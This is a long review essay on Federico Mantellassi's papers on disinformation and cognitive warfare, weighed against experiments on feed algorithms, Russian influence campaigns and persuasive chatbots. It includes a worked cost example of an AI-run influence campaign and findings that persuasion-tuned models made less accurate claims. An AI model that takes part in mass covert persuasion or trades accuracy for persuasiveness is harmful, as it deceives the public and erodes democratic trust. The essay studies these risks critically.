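# Federico Mantellassi on cognitive warfare, AI-enabled disinformation and information manipulation

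## Mantellassi's work and his early account of disinformation

Federico Mantellassi is a researcher in Geneva who works on emerging technologies and international security. Between 2020 and 2023 he wrote a few policy papers, some with colleagues, on how governments and other groups could use social media, artificial intelligence and brain technology to manipulate what people believe. The papers are part of a wider debate, which intensified after the 2016 US election and the Brexit vote, about whether online platforms have made democracies easier to destabilise.

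Mantellassi joined the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) in 2018, according to his GCSP biography. The centre is an international foundation that trains officials, hosts diplomatic dialogue and does policy research. He has a master's degree in intelligence and international security from King's College London, and at GCSP he coordinated the Polymath Initiative, an effort to build a community of scientists who can work with policymakers. He is now a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), which is autonomous and relies on voluntary funding.

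Mantellassi gives his views on disinformation in five texts. He wrote three of them alone: the blog post *#OnlyTogether can we stop the spread of disinformation; democracy depends on it* (GCSP, 18 November 2020), the AI overview *In focus* (GCSP, April 2022), and the three-page paper *Digital Authoritarianism* (GCSP, 16 February 2023). He wrote the other two with Jean-Marc Rickli, who heads GCSP's research on emerging risks. *Our Digital Future* (Rickli and Mantellassi, 2022) considers the security problems of virtual worlds. *Peace of Mind* (Rickli, Mantellassi and Glasser, 2023) examines cognitive warfare, meaning covert efforts to shape how an adversary's people understand and decide.

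Since then he has written mostly about neurotechnology, the devices that record or alter brain activity. *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain* (Mantellassi and Madziwa, 2025) has a short subsection on disinformation and cognitive warfare. Mantellassi also helped draft *Innovations Dialogue 2025* (Grand-Clément, He and colleagues, 2026), a conference report on neurotechnology. Recorded talks by him on disinformation are hard to find. The conference programme (UNIDIR, 2025) lists him only as moderator of a panel on neurotechnology's risks.

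### From selling attention to distrusting elections

In the 2020 post, Mantellassi uses "misinformation" for false information of any kind. He defines disinformation as verifiably false content that someone makes and spreads for money or to deceive the public, and that may cause public harm. The definition covers both a website owner seeking advertising revenue and a state interfering in a rival's election.

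Mantellassi grants that lying is as old as people are, but says its scale and aim have changed. Social media companies make money by selling their users' attention, so they gain from whatever keeps people looking. Sensational or emotional material does that better than sober reporting, and therefore spreads further. Because many people get their news from these feeds, a false story can reach a large audience very quickly. The companies also collect a great deal of data on each user, which lets campaigns target the people most likely to respond and lets platforms fill each feed with material to the user's taste. People end up in what he calls "content bubbles", where they rarely meet an opposing view.

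None of this requires anyone to intend harm, but malicious actors, foreign and domestic, then exploit it. They flood the internet with false claims, bring fringe ideas into mainstream political debate and crowd that debate with competing "facts". Eventually citizens no longer agree on what is factual, and reasoning stops changing their minds. Trust in the press and government falls, and voters lose the reliable information that Mantellassi thinks they need to choose their officials.

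Mantellassi's example was the 2020 US presidential election, held two weeks before he published. Donald Trump had repeatedly made false claims that mail-in ballots were unreliable and that the election was fraudulent, and had declared victory early. Mantellassi argued that this had reduced faith in the election system, led some people to reject the result and in some cases set off protests outside polling stations. He thought it put the peaceful transfer of power seriously in question, and seven weeks after he published, a crowd attacked the US Capitol.

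So the warning was a good one, but the example is weaker evidence for the mechanism. The claims came from a sitting president with constant press and television coverage, who needed neither personal data nor a content bubble to reach his voters. The case illustrates the final step, the loss of trust, but doesn't show how much the feeds contributed to it.

The April 2022 overview of AI repeats the argument and explains more of how the systems work. Machine-learning systems adjust each user's recommendations to maximise time on the platform, and Mantellassi describes the spread of disinformation as an unintended consequence that states and other organisations have since learned to use deliberately. He adds that AI can also produce falsehoods. Language models can write misleading articles and posts automatically, and deepfakes (realistic AI-made images, audio or video of people and events) could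 leave the public unable to trust what it sees and hears. This loss of trust was still mostly a prediction in 2022, when he noted that people were using deepfakes disproportionately against women, to put their likenesses into pornography.

### Virtual worlds and data from the body

Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021 and promised to build a metaverse, an immersive virtual environment where people would work, play, hold meetings and buy property through avatars. Five months later, Rickli and Mantellassi put the company's reported investment at $10 billion. They expected the project to bring every problem of social media into more of daily life.

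Their main addition to the 2020 account is about the data that headsets can collect. A social media company knows what its users click on. A headset can also record how they move, where they look and how their bodies respond to a particular stimulus, and Rickli and Mantellassi pointed out that some headsets already had sensors for brain activity. Eye movements alone reveal what holds a person's attention. Rickli and Mantellassi argued that better data would make profiles more accurate, which would give companies more power over behaviour. They based that last inference on writing about "surveillance capitalism", chiefly Shoshana Zuboff's 2019 book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, which is mainly about companies steering consumers for profit. They offered no evidence that bodily data makes political persuasion more effective.

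They also thought the setting itself would help manipulators. Disinformation would become more effective as the surroundings came to feel real, and bubbles would be harder to leave. Moderators would have to follow speech, gestures and body movements instead of text and video. They cited press reports of internal Meta memos that called this "practically impossible" at any meaningful scale. Their pessimism drew on Facebook's record, including its failure to stop people using the platform to stoke ethnic violence in Ethiopia and Myanmar.

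Late in the paper, Rickli and Mantellassi turn to states. Whoever controls the infrastructure of a virtual world could alter what its users take for reality, so governments might use one to shift the norms of another country's population. Rickli and Mantellassi then discuss neurotechnology, which might one day let people navigate such worlds by thought, and from there move to cognitive warfare. They write that it aims to change how a target group thinks, and thereby how it acts, by targeting the basic beliefs of civilians as well as soldiers. The paper came out seventeen months before *Peace of Mind* made cognitive warfare its main subject.

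Nearly every step of this argument is conditional, as the authors acknowledged. They described the metaverse as a vision of what the internet might become, and warned that companies hoping to profit from it might well oversell it. No single virtual world merged with physical surroundings has appeared since. The argument about data has held up better than the vision of virtual worlds. Mantellassi and Madziwa point to the augmented-reality glasses that Meta launched in September 2025, which the wearer controls through a "Neural Band" on the wrist. They still think such data could make influence campaigns more personal, but they now make the milder claim that this is "potentially making them more effective".

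### Democracies as buyers and sellers

By February 2023 Mantellassi was treating disinformation as part of a broader problem, "digital authoritarianism". He loosely defines this as a state's use of digital technology for social control, repression and surveillance, or to strengthen its rule in other ways. AI matters because it lets a government watch a whole population and single out particular groups at the same time. His leading cases are Russia and China. He had also become more careful in describing China's social credit system. In April 2022 he called it a prime example of AI surveillance shaping citizens' behaviour, but ten months later he wrote that people often mistake it for a centralised national system, when it exists only as smaller versions in some cities.

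He also criticises democracies. Much of the technology is Western in origin, and he names France, the United States, Germany and Japan as countries that both sell it and use it. His examples include COVID tracing apps, police facial recognition in Britain and the American surveillance programmes that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. He concedes that the United States did not use those programmes for social control and that surveillance is not unlawful in itself, but he argues that cheap, constant and automated collection, often without proper safeguards, makes abuse more likely under any government. His examples support the claim that the technology makes abuse easier and more tempting, but they do not establish that the democracies he lists have become more authoritarian as a result.

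The second half of the paper returns to feeds and echo chambers, in stronger terms than before. Mantellassi writes that the power of echo chambers and online disinformation to influence election results was "in full display" in 2016, in the US election and the Brexit vote. This is the boldest causal claim in his solo writing on the subject, though he doesn't estimate how many votes echo chambers or disinformation changed. The claim depends on feeds working as the 2020 post described.

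### What happens when researchers change the feed

Researchers can test part of that directly by changing what people see and then measuring their attitudes. In the best-known attempt, during the 2020 US election that Mantellassi had used as his example, academics working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. They published the results in 2023. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) summarises them: the switch substantially changed the political content people saw and lowered their engagement, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

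Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, report that the Meta experiments also found no effect from exposure to sources on a user's own political side. Like-minded content was common on Meta's platforms, so something like a bubble did exist, but it seemed to have no effect over the period of the study. Field experiments that increased contact with the other side have both lowered and raised polarisation, so such contact is not a dependable cure.

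Piccardi and colleagues suspected that these treatments were too broad, because a chronological feed changes everything at once although the problem might be one kind of post. They built a browser extension that reordered people's feeds on X as they scrolled. A language model scored each political post for eight traits, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and biased treatment of political facts, and the extension acted on posts with at least four. The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with feeds unchanged for the first three, and 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans completed it. One treatment moved these posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91 per cent compared with the control group. The other added about eleven of them to the feed each day.

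The researchers measured affective polarisation, or dislike of the opposing party, on a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Both results were only just statistically significant, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for the warming of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Anger and sadness changed by about four to five points out of 100 while people were scrolling, but these effects had disappeared by the final survey. *Science* published the study in 2025, and Northeastern Global News reports the same shift of about two points in each direction. The researchers compare the shift to roughly three years of change in American partisan feeling, but they took the last measurement a day after the experiment ended, and it is unknown whether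 the shift lasts longer than a week or two.

This is the most encouraging evidence so far for Mantellassi's account, since it shows that the ranking of emotional political content can change how citizens regard each other. It also complicates the commercial part of his argument. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but in an exploratory analysis hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones, and demoting the hostile posts had no measurable effect on time spent, reposts or likes. If that holds up, platforms have less of a commercial reason to favour hostility than he supposes. Hostile posts are also not necessarily false, and the experiment did not measure whether people came to believe untrue things or to distrust elections, which is the last step in his argument.

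Gauthier and colleagues found that switching X's feed algorithm on changed political attitudes, an effect the Meta study could have missed. Over about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, they paid X users in the United States to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, and 4,965 people finished. Switching the algorithm off changed no political attitudes, just as on Facebook. Among the roughly 1,200 people who had used the chronological feed before, those moved to the algorithmic feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively. On an index of all the policy and news questions, they moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, a small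 effect.

The algorithm led people to follow conservative activist accounts, and they kept following them after it was turned off, which plausibly explains the asymmetry. An experiment that only removes an algorithm from people who have used it for years may therefore find no effect, even if the algorithm had a considerable effect at the start. This somewhat weakens the Meta result. However, the people who moved were an unusual group, because only 24 per cent of participants had been using the chronological feed, which was not the default.

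Neither switch affected affective polarisation or party allegiance, which fits poorly with bubbles, since they should push the two sides further apart. The drift on X was in one direction. The shift over the Trump investigations does seem to have been concentrated among Trump's more loyal supporters, and the algorithm demoted posts from traditional media, both of which fit Mantellassi's account. But the overall result is closer to a different worry in his 2023 paper, that a few private and unaccountable companies now have great influence over political life. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, so it would be too simple to attribute the result to Elon Musk, who bought the platform in 2022.

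## Cognitive warfare and why AI is expected to make it stronger

In Mantellassi's earlier papers, social media companies help manipulators more or less by accident. *Peace of Mind*, which he wrote with Rickli and Glasser, is about the manipulators themselves. It argues that states have long had reasons to undermine their rivals from within, but that doing so took too much labour to achieve much, and that AI can now do this work. The three therefore expect governments to rely more on manipulation and less on force. GCSP published the paper in August 2023, nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

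### Subversion aimed at the mind

The argument starts from subversion, a concept Rickli and colleagues take from Lennart Maschmeyer, a security researcher at ETH Zürich. *The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021) defines it as exploiting weaknesses to get secretly inside a system of rules and practices, then taking control of that system and using it to harm an adversary. The traditional method is to send a spy into an organisation to gain influence there. Subversion differs from war because it works by exploitation instead of force, and from diplomacy because it is secret and works through the adversary's own institutions. It appeals to governments because they expect it to cost less than war and carry less risk of escalation. The results can range from a shift in public opinion to sabotage or, at the extreme, the fall of a government.

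Rickli and colleagues define cognitive warfare as any subversion operation that aims to affect how individuals or populations understand and decide, to achieve strategic objectives. It can come before, during or after fighting, and it falls outside current international definitions of an act of war. They call the mind the sixth domain of warfare, after land, sea, air, outer space and cyberspace.

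They distinguish cognitive warfare from information warfare using Hung and Hung's *How China's Cognitive Warfare Works* (2022). Information warfare tries to control the flow of information, for instance by blocking a news site, while cognitive warfare tries to control how people respond to the information that reaches them. For example, *Inside China's Cognitive Warfare Playbook Against Taiwan* (2026), from the American think tank FPRI, reports that Chinese-controlled bots on Taiwanese social media put less effort into promoting a single pro-China story than into making people distrust their government. A reader could reject most of what the bots post and still end up less willing to believe officials or fight for them.

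The line is less clear in practice, because Rickli and colleagues apply the term "cognitive warfare" to more than their own definition covers. They also quote Hung and Hung's view that only cognitive warfare is "specifically dedicated to brain control", through weaponised neuroscience. Yet their most prominent example is Russia's use of fake social media accounts around the 2016 US election, which needed no neuroscience. They also include recruitment by Islamic State, much of which was open propaganda rather than secret infiltration.

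### The four limits

Rickli and colleagues list four things that kept subversion from achieving more:

- **Resources:** a state had to train agents and get them into the adversary's institutions.
- **Coordination:** wearing down a society meant running many different activities over a long period.
- **Scope:** a campaign to change national opinion had to reach a large audience.
- **Granularity:** manipulators needed detailed knowledge of how particular people and groups think, and where they are vulnerable.

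Mostly only powerful states could manage all this, and even they usually had limited success, as Russia did in Ukraine.

An invented example shows how AI could make influence campaigns larger and cheaper. A government wants to turn people in a neighbouring country against a defence treaty, so it pays 40 speakers of the local language $2,000 a month each to argue with them online. Each speaker manages 20 proper conversations a day, so in a month of 25 working days the team holds 20,000 conversations for $80,000, or $4 each. The government then switches to a language model. It keeps five of the staff, for $10,000 a month, and spends another $10,000 on computing at two cents a conversation. The campaign now holds 500,000 conversations a month, 25 times as many as before, for a quarter of the money, or 4 cents each including wages.

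AI loosens all four limits at once. A political party or a rich individual could now afford the operation, and five people can run it because software does most of the coordinating. The audience is now a sizeable part of a small country, and the model can adapt each conversation to whatever the campaign knows about the person. Rickli and colleagues conclude that the barriers to entry will become "negligible" for both states and non-state actors.

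But these figures measure output, not persuasion. The people in the neighbouring country have no more free time than before, many of them will ignore a stranger's messages, and supporters of the treaty can use the same model.

The list also omits Maschmeyer's main explanation for why subversion disappoints, although Rickli and colleagues cite him for the four limits. He argues that an operation needs speed, intensity (how severe its effects are and how many targets it hits) and control, and that improving one tends to weaken the other two. For example, hitting more targets makes discovery more likely, and a discovered operation usually fails because the victim can arrest the spy or delete the virus. Maschmeyer accepts that computer viruses can reach far more targets than spies could because they spread automatically, but he says that reaching more targets still makes an operation harder to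 keep secret.

Generating text with AI does not obviously remove this limit either, since half a million conversations give investigators much more to find than 20,000 do. But an online influence campaign can probably survive exposure better than a spy can, because its operators can open new accounts, and people who have changed their minds may not change them back when they learn who was behind the messages. So AI greatly weakens the limits that come from labour, but only partly removes the ones Maschmeyer describes. He maintains his view in a later book, which Ewbank (2025) reviews. Healey (2022) thinks the trilemma leaves out important factors and underrates cyber operations.

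### More data, better tools and chatbots that learn

Rickli and colleagues describe an indirect and a direct way for technology to strengthen cognitive warfare. The indirect way, which Mantellassi's earlier papers also describe, doesn't depend on anyone building a weapon. As more of life moves online, manipulators can reach people in more places and use more of their personal data.

AI can strengthen cognitive warfare directly, through tools built for it or easily adapted to it. Their examples are bot networks coordinated by AI, AI-generated content, "emotional AI" that adjusts to the target's mood, and brain interfaces that cause false perceptions. The first two are now routine. The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) reports that state and non-state groups use AI to mass-produce synthetic content and bots to distribute it.

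Rickli and colleagues write that a large language model such as ChatGPT could collect data on its user and use that data to "nudge and influence with great efficiency". It would learn which prompts, methods and topics work on that person, and at what times of day the person is "most susceptible to manipulation", and would update this picture in real time.

This is their most specific claim about AI. The earlier papers discuss targeted advertising, where an advertiser guesses what might move someone and waits for a click, but a chatbot can also respond to the person's objections. The passage is only a prediction, however, and the sources they cite for it are commentary in the *New York Times* and *The Atlantic*, not experiments.

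They also don't say who would run the chatbot. A foreign government does not control ChatGPT, so it would have to run bots that pose as people, attract users to its own model, or get its material into the answers of other companies' models. There are signs of the last method. The Soufan Center reports that language models occasionally link to websites and posts that belong to foreign information operations. If that became common, a campaign could reach people through an assistant they already trusted, but it would learn nothing about them.

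Deepfakes play almost no part in this argument. *Peace of Mind* names them once in its main text, as an example of a technology that took governments by surprise, and Mantellassi's other work on disinformation mentions them only in passing. The argument depends on profiling and conversation, which makes the threat harder to counter by detecting fakes, since a chatbot could manipulate someone with true statements chosen for that person.

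### Why democracies, and why an arms race

Rickli and colleagues think democracies are the most exposed to cognitive warfare, mainly because of how they regulate speech. Foreign governments can enter an open information environment as easily as anyone else, and free-speech law sometimes protects what they do there. When a campaign succeeds, people who sincerely believe its message also spread it on their own initiative, so the sponsor can plausibly deny responsibility.

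Small Wars Journal's *Cognitive Warfare Runs on Data* (2026), by the security researcher Robert Green, describes another disadvantage. American law and norms stop the military and intelligence agencies from collecting data on Americans or running influence operations against them, while foreign governments can do both. Green wants to keep those protections and make Americans' data harder to get.

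These are good reasons to think that foreign messages can easily reach people in democracies. But Rickli and colleagues do not compare democracies with closed societies, so they don't show whether democracies are easier to damage. Censors can keep out foreign messages, but censored countries also have fewer independent journalists to expose a campaign, and their citizens may have less reason to believe official denials.

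Rickli and colleagues also expect cognitive warfare to make international relations less stable. AI and neurotechnology have both civilian and military uses, and governments that fear falling behind may avoid regulating them strictly. The researchers think this could start arms races and prevent norms on mental privacy and manipulation from forming. An arms race could start even if the techniques work poorly, because governments only have to believe that they work, or that a rival believes they do. Rickli and colleagues say that uncertainty about the effects is part of what makes such operations attractive.

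Rickli and colleagues then apply offence-defence theory, which holds that conflict is more likely when attacking is easier than defending, and that technology largely determines which is easier. Cognitive warfare seems to favour the attacker, because a country may not know it is under attack and will struggle to defend itself even if it does. A government that could be attacked at any moment, and could deny its own attacks, has an incentive to act before its rivals do. They call this a "first use" dynamic.

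That last step is weaker than the argument about arms races. In a military crisis, striking first can be an advantage because it destroys weapons that the other side would have used. A disinformation campaign leaves the rival's bots and staff intact, so striking first gains much less. Because attacks are hard to detect, a government may also miss one and not retaliate, or suspect attacks everywhere and retaliate against the wrong country. The premises better support a prediction of constant, low-level use by many states, which is close to the "unpeace" that the paper describes as already here.

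### Is cognitive warfare one thing?

Rickli and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that there was no consensus on what cognitive warfare means, and there still is none. *Cognitive Warfare*, a 2025 report from NATO's Chief Scientist that does not represent NATO's official position, describes the aim as exploiting human cognition to "disrupt, undermine, influence, or modify human decision-making". Under this description, attackers can use "any means" and need not choose a specific audience or know how its behaviour will change. Taken literally, this could cover a rumour, a hacked power station or an air raid meant to frighten a city into surrender.

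The NATO scientists also differ from Rickli and colleagues on two points. They treat cognition as cutting across the recognised domains of warfare (land, sea, air, space and cyberspace), and say it is not one of them. They also consider precise targeting optional, whereas *Peace of Mind* treats it as a large part of what makes the threat new.

Alessia Dorigoni, a researcher with a background in psychology, objects to this kind of breadth in Small Wars Journal's *Beyond Cognitive Warfare* (2026). She calls the term a catchall that hides the different ways operations work. Some exploit confirmation bias, the tendency to accept what fits existing beliefs. Others overload people's attention with competing messages, or create enough ambiguity that officials hesitate. Each needs a different defence. She also thinks that "warfare" wrongly suggests the target knows about the fight, and that it encourages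 governments to wait for a campaign before responding. She would rather distinguish separate "cognitive battles", though that phrase still uses the language of war, and aim for "cognitive security", which means protecting how people and institutions make decisions before anyone exploits the weaknesses.

Her criticism applies more strongly to NATO's definition than to the one in *Peace of Mind*, which at least requires subversion and a strategic objective. But it does affect the claim by Rickli and colleagues that cognitive warfare is "increasingly effective". Generative AI clearly makes it easier to flood a debate with text, but that doesn't show that it makes individuals easier to persuade or that it can slow down a ministry in a crisis. Because all three are called cognitive warfare, evidence about the first can be mistaken for evidence about the others.

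More recent definitions disagree on this point. Small Wars Journal's *Defining Cognitive Warfare* (2026) centres the term on human decisions. Green thinks the profiling of personal data at scale separates cognitive warfare from propaganda, which is close to the view in *Peace of Mind*. Pîrlogeanu (2026), in *The Mechanism of Cognitive Warfare*, argues that it wears down people's judgment with repeated signals of threat and does not change their beliefs. If Green is right, the greatest danger from AI is a system that knows its target well, but on Pîrlogeanu's account volume and repetition matter more, and a crude bot network might do as much harm as a perceptive chatbot. The US Congress ordered the Department of War to settle on a definition by 31 March 2026, but Green reports that the deadline passed without a public one.

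### What the brain devices can do

The claims about neurotechnology are the weakest part of *Peace of Mind*. Rickli and colleagues write that brain scanners and brain-computer interfaces can record a target's neural processes and even influence thought patterns directly. They mention functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. But it requires a person to lie still inside a large machine, so it is of little use for secretly manipulating a population.

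Two years later, Mantellassi and Madziwa were more cautious. They identify three obstacles: the components have technical limits, implants and signals degrade in the body, and scientists still do not fully understand the brain. They expect these problems to keep hampering the reliable use of advanced devices by both civilians and armies. Military uses are at a very early stage, and much of the research is still in laboratories in a few countries.

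Current uses of neurotechnology are mostly medical. Some paralysed patients can operate a computer by thought, and brain stimulation can treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease. Consumers can buy headbands that monitor brainwaves and give feedback on focus or stress. According to Grand-Clément and colleagues' summary of what experts told UNIDIR's 2025 conference, wearable interfaces for controlling devices are still slow, noisy and inaccurate, and cannot decode complex thoughts. Researchers have begun to decode inner speech, but only in the laboratory.

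Mantellassi and Madziwa briefly discuss manipulation. Besides repeating that brain data could make influence campaigns more personal, they warn that armed forces could use such data to monitor and manipulate their own personnel. They note that researchers have developed techniques to strengthen or erase selected memories, which could have clinical uses but might also become weapons. They describe commanders steering soldiers' behaviour through implants as one of the more speculative uses. They avoid the terms "brain hacking" and "neuroweapons" as too vague, yet use "cognitive warfare" in a heading without defining it.

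For now, neurotechnology matters to this argument mainly as another source of personal data. A foreign government can't secretly fit a population with implants, but it might buy or steal readings from devices that people choose to wear. Grand-Clément and colleagues record a warning that real-time brain data, combined with what companies already know about a person, could allow persuasion "at moments of maximum susceptibility". This is almost the same fear as in the passage about chatbots, except that brain sensors would provide better data. Chatbots don't need those sensors because they can start with what people type.

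## Does AI-enabled manipulation change what people believe and do?

Rickli and colleagues' main evidence for the power of cognitive warfare is Russia's campaign around the 2016 US election. The Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg organisation that ran fake social media accounts, drew more than 263.5 million engagements on Facebook and Instagram. They add that at least 50,000 bots and 3,000 fake accounts posted regularly on Twitter before the vote. The campaign took place years before ChatGPT, so it can only show whether online manipulation worked when people still had to write most of the content.

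### What the 2016 numbers measure

The engagement figure matches data that the platforms gave to the US Senate's intelligence committee. DiResta, Shaffer and colleagues, in *The Tactics & Tropes of the Internet Research Agency*, counted about 76.5 million engagements on Facebook and 187 million on Instagram. But the posts ran from January 2015 to October 2017, almost a year past the election. Oxford Internet Institute's *The IRA and Political Polarization in the United States* (2018) reports that the agency posted substantially more on both platforms after the vote. The largest increase was on Instagram, which supplied 71 per cent of the engagements. The agency's most popular post about Trump appeared three days after his inauguration. So the total includes many reactions that came too late to affect the result.

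Engagement is also a poor measure of persuasion. About 84 per cent of the engagements were likes, and a committed Trump supporter could like a pro-Trump meme without changing his vote. Most posts on a typical page weren't political and celebrated the group the page was aimed at, such as Texans or veterans. DiResta and colleagues add that click farms may have produced some of the Instagram activity. They still consider the operation large and sophisticated, and the data support that. But the platforms withheld users' comments and any record of how people came to follow the accounts, which makes the operation's effect hard to judge.

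*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) came much closer to measuring persuasion. The researchers surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the election. They also collected the posts that appeared in each person's feed between the two surveys, to check whether people who had more posts from the Russian campaign in their feeds changed their minds more.

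Most respondents had hardly any posts from Russian accounts in their feeds, and one per cent accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure. Strong Republicans, who needed the least persuading, had about nine times as many of these posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained four Russian posts a day, against 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's positions on eight issues, their sense of how far apart the candidates were, or their vote. Their best estimate was that the Russian posts had changed Trump's vote among these users by −0.18 percentage points, with a 90 per cent interval from −1.15 to 0.78.

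The top of that range is about as large as Trump's margins in Pennsylvania and Wisconsin and more than three times his margin in Michigan. Those three states decided the election. But only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so the effect on the whole electorate would have been much smaller.

This is good evidence against a large effect on Twitter, though it can't rule out a modest one. One per cent of the sample is only 15 people, so the estimates depend heavily on a few users. For most attitudes the researchers could exclude only effects above 0.2 standard deviations, and Gauthier and colleagues found a smaller shift than that from X's algorithm. The study also leaves out Instagram, where the agency did best, and Russia's theft and leaking of Democratic Party emails. Eady and colleagues accept that the wider campaign may have damaged faith in American elections, perhaps through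 second-order effects. News coverage of Russian interference could have done that even if the posts persuaded nobody.

### Ukraine, where manipulation should have worked

Sceptics have a stronger case in Ukraine, because Russia had almost every advantage there. The two countries are close in language and culture, many Ukrainians distrusted their own government, and Russia kept up its efforts for years. Maschmeyer (2021), in *Digital Disinformation*, describes a Kremlin plan, leaked in 2013, to stop Ukraine signing an agreement with the European Union and bring the country into a Russian-led customs union. The plan called for propaganda through the owners of television channels and did not mention digital media. Moscow did persuade President Yanukovych to abandon the EU talks, but the plan failed because this set off the protests that brought down his government. Russia then took Crimea and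 part of the Donbas, and Maschmeyer finds that digital disinformation played no significant role in either.

To compare television with social media, Maschmeyer, Abrahams and colleagues (2025), in *Donetsk don't tell*, asked 903 Ukrainians which media they used and whether they agreed with 15 Russian-sponsored narratives, for example that Western capitalists were behind Ukraine's land reforms. After allowing for age, region and other characteristics, they found that people who watched three television channels controlled by Viktor Medvedchuk, an ally of Putin, were more likely to agree with 14 of the 15. People who followed partisan Telegram and YouTube channels were more likely to have heard most of the narratives but were more likely to agree with only one. Five anonymous Telegram channels that Ukrainian journalists considered major outlets for disinformation together had about 428,000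 subscribers, less than 1 per cent of the population.

Maschmeyer and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two media work. A television station already has an audience that trusts it to some extent, and it can repeat a message at no extra cost. A new social media account has no followers or reputation, and depends on a secret algorithm to spread its posts. Even television had only a limited effect. Regular viewers of the Medvedchuk channels were only 13 per cent more likely to want closer relations with Russia, and Ukraine as a whole kept moving towards the West. The researchers suggest that this is arguably why Russia invaded in 2022.

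The survey cannot establish causation. More people agreed with the narratives than had ever heard them, so many viewers may have chosen channels that suited views they already held. Maschmeyer also cites research by Leonid Peisakhin and Arturas Rozenas, which found that Russian television increased votes for pro-Russian parties in Ukraine's 2014 elections. Propaganda can therefore change votes, at least when a trusted outlet repeats it for a long time to a receptive audience. But the Ukrainian evidence undermines the idea that social media made propaganda much more powerful.

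### Which of the trade-offs AI eases

Rickli and colleagues cite this work. They concede that disinformation and cyberattacks have had "a mixed track record of achieving strategic ends", but they expect AI to remove the limits that held such operations back. Whether AI will do so depends on the trade-off Maschmeyer describes between speed, intensity and control.

AI helps subversion most by speeding it up. Subversion is slow mainly because operatives have to learn how their target works, including its language and politics. The Internet Research Agency trained more than a thousand people and spent over $25 million, and its staff learned American culture well enough to use different memes for young and old conservatives. A language model already contains much of that knowledge, but it doesn't come with an audience, and building a following or a trusted outlet still takes time.

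AI also makes campaigns more intense, at least in the number of people they can address. If chatbots also persuade each person more effectively than earlier propaganda did, the Ukrainian and American results would be a poor guide to future effects.

AI gives operators less help with control. It gives them some, because a bot won't defect, as a spy might, and they can see at once from its conversations how people respond. But they still don't control the platform, which can delete their accounts, or what a society does once opinion moves, as Moscow learned when Yanukovych fell. In his reply to Healey, Maschmeyer argued that such operations become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. If that also holds for influence campaigns, AI would help governments more with slow, low-stakes agitation than with winning a particular vote by a particular date.

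### Experiments with persuasive chatbots

Researchers have since tested much of what *Peace of Mind* predicted about chatbots. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group.

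The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved people's views by almost 12 points. GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message it had written, and GPT-4.5 was 52 per cent more persuasive. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed between 36 and 42 per cent of the original effect.

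Hackenburg and colleagues found that personal data added very little to the models' persuasive effect. They gave some models the participant's starting opinion and reasons, and trained others on details such as age, gender, ideology and party. These methods raised the effect by 0.43 points on average, and none added more than one point. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with telling it only to be as persuasive as possible.

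This is a serious problem for the claim by Rickli and colleagues that a chatbot would influence people "with great efficiency" by learning their individual weaknesses, though it doesn't completely refute it. The models had survey answers and one conversation rather than months of messages, and nobody tested whether people are easier to persuade at certain times of day. Even without a profile, every model could respond to what its participant typed, which may partly explain why conversation worked better than a written message. But on present evidence, a campaign would gain more from a model that argues well than from a large file on each voter.

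The experiments give more support to the brief's warning that almost anyone will be able to use AI to manipulate people. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies from a small open model would be most persuasive, and used that reply. This raised the small model's effect from about six points to nine, matching a much larger commercial model. The researchers note that many small open models can run on a laptop. They also found that methods that made models more persuasive made their claims less accurate, so an operator who trains only for persuasion may produce disinformation unintentionally.

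Votes are harder to change than opinions on issues, at least in the United States. In a December 2025 paper in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues had chatbots talk with about 2,300 Americans before the 2024 election and argue for one of the presidential candidates. The chatbots moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland the effects were around 10 points, perhaps because people there had less fixed views of the candidates.

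Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues and paid them to prepare. The AI systems were still 4.6 points more persuasive. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person, depending on the type of human persuader.

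The advantage seems to come from quantity. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. This suggests that current models persuade by producing relevant arguments faster than a person can, rather than through special insight into the human mind. The weak result for personal data also fits this explanation.

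The same team also measured behaviour and found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children. That is the best evidence so far that these systems can change what people do. Still, giving to a well-known charity during a study is easier than refusing military service or switching parties.

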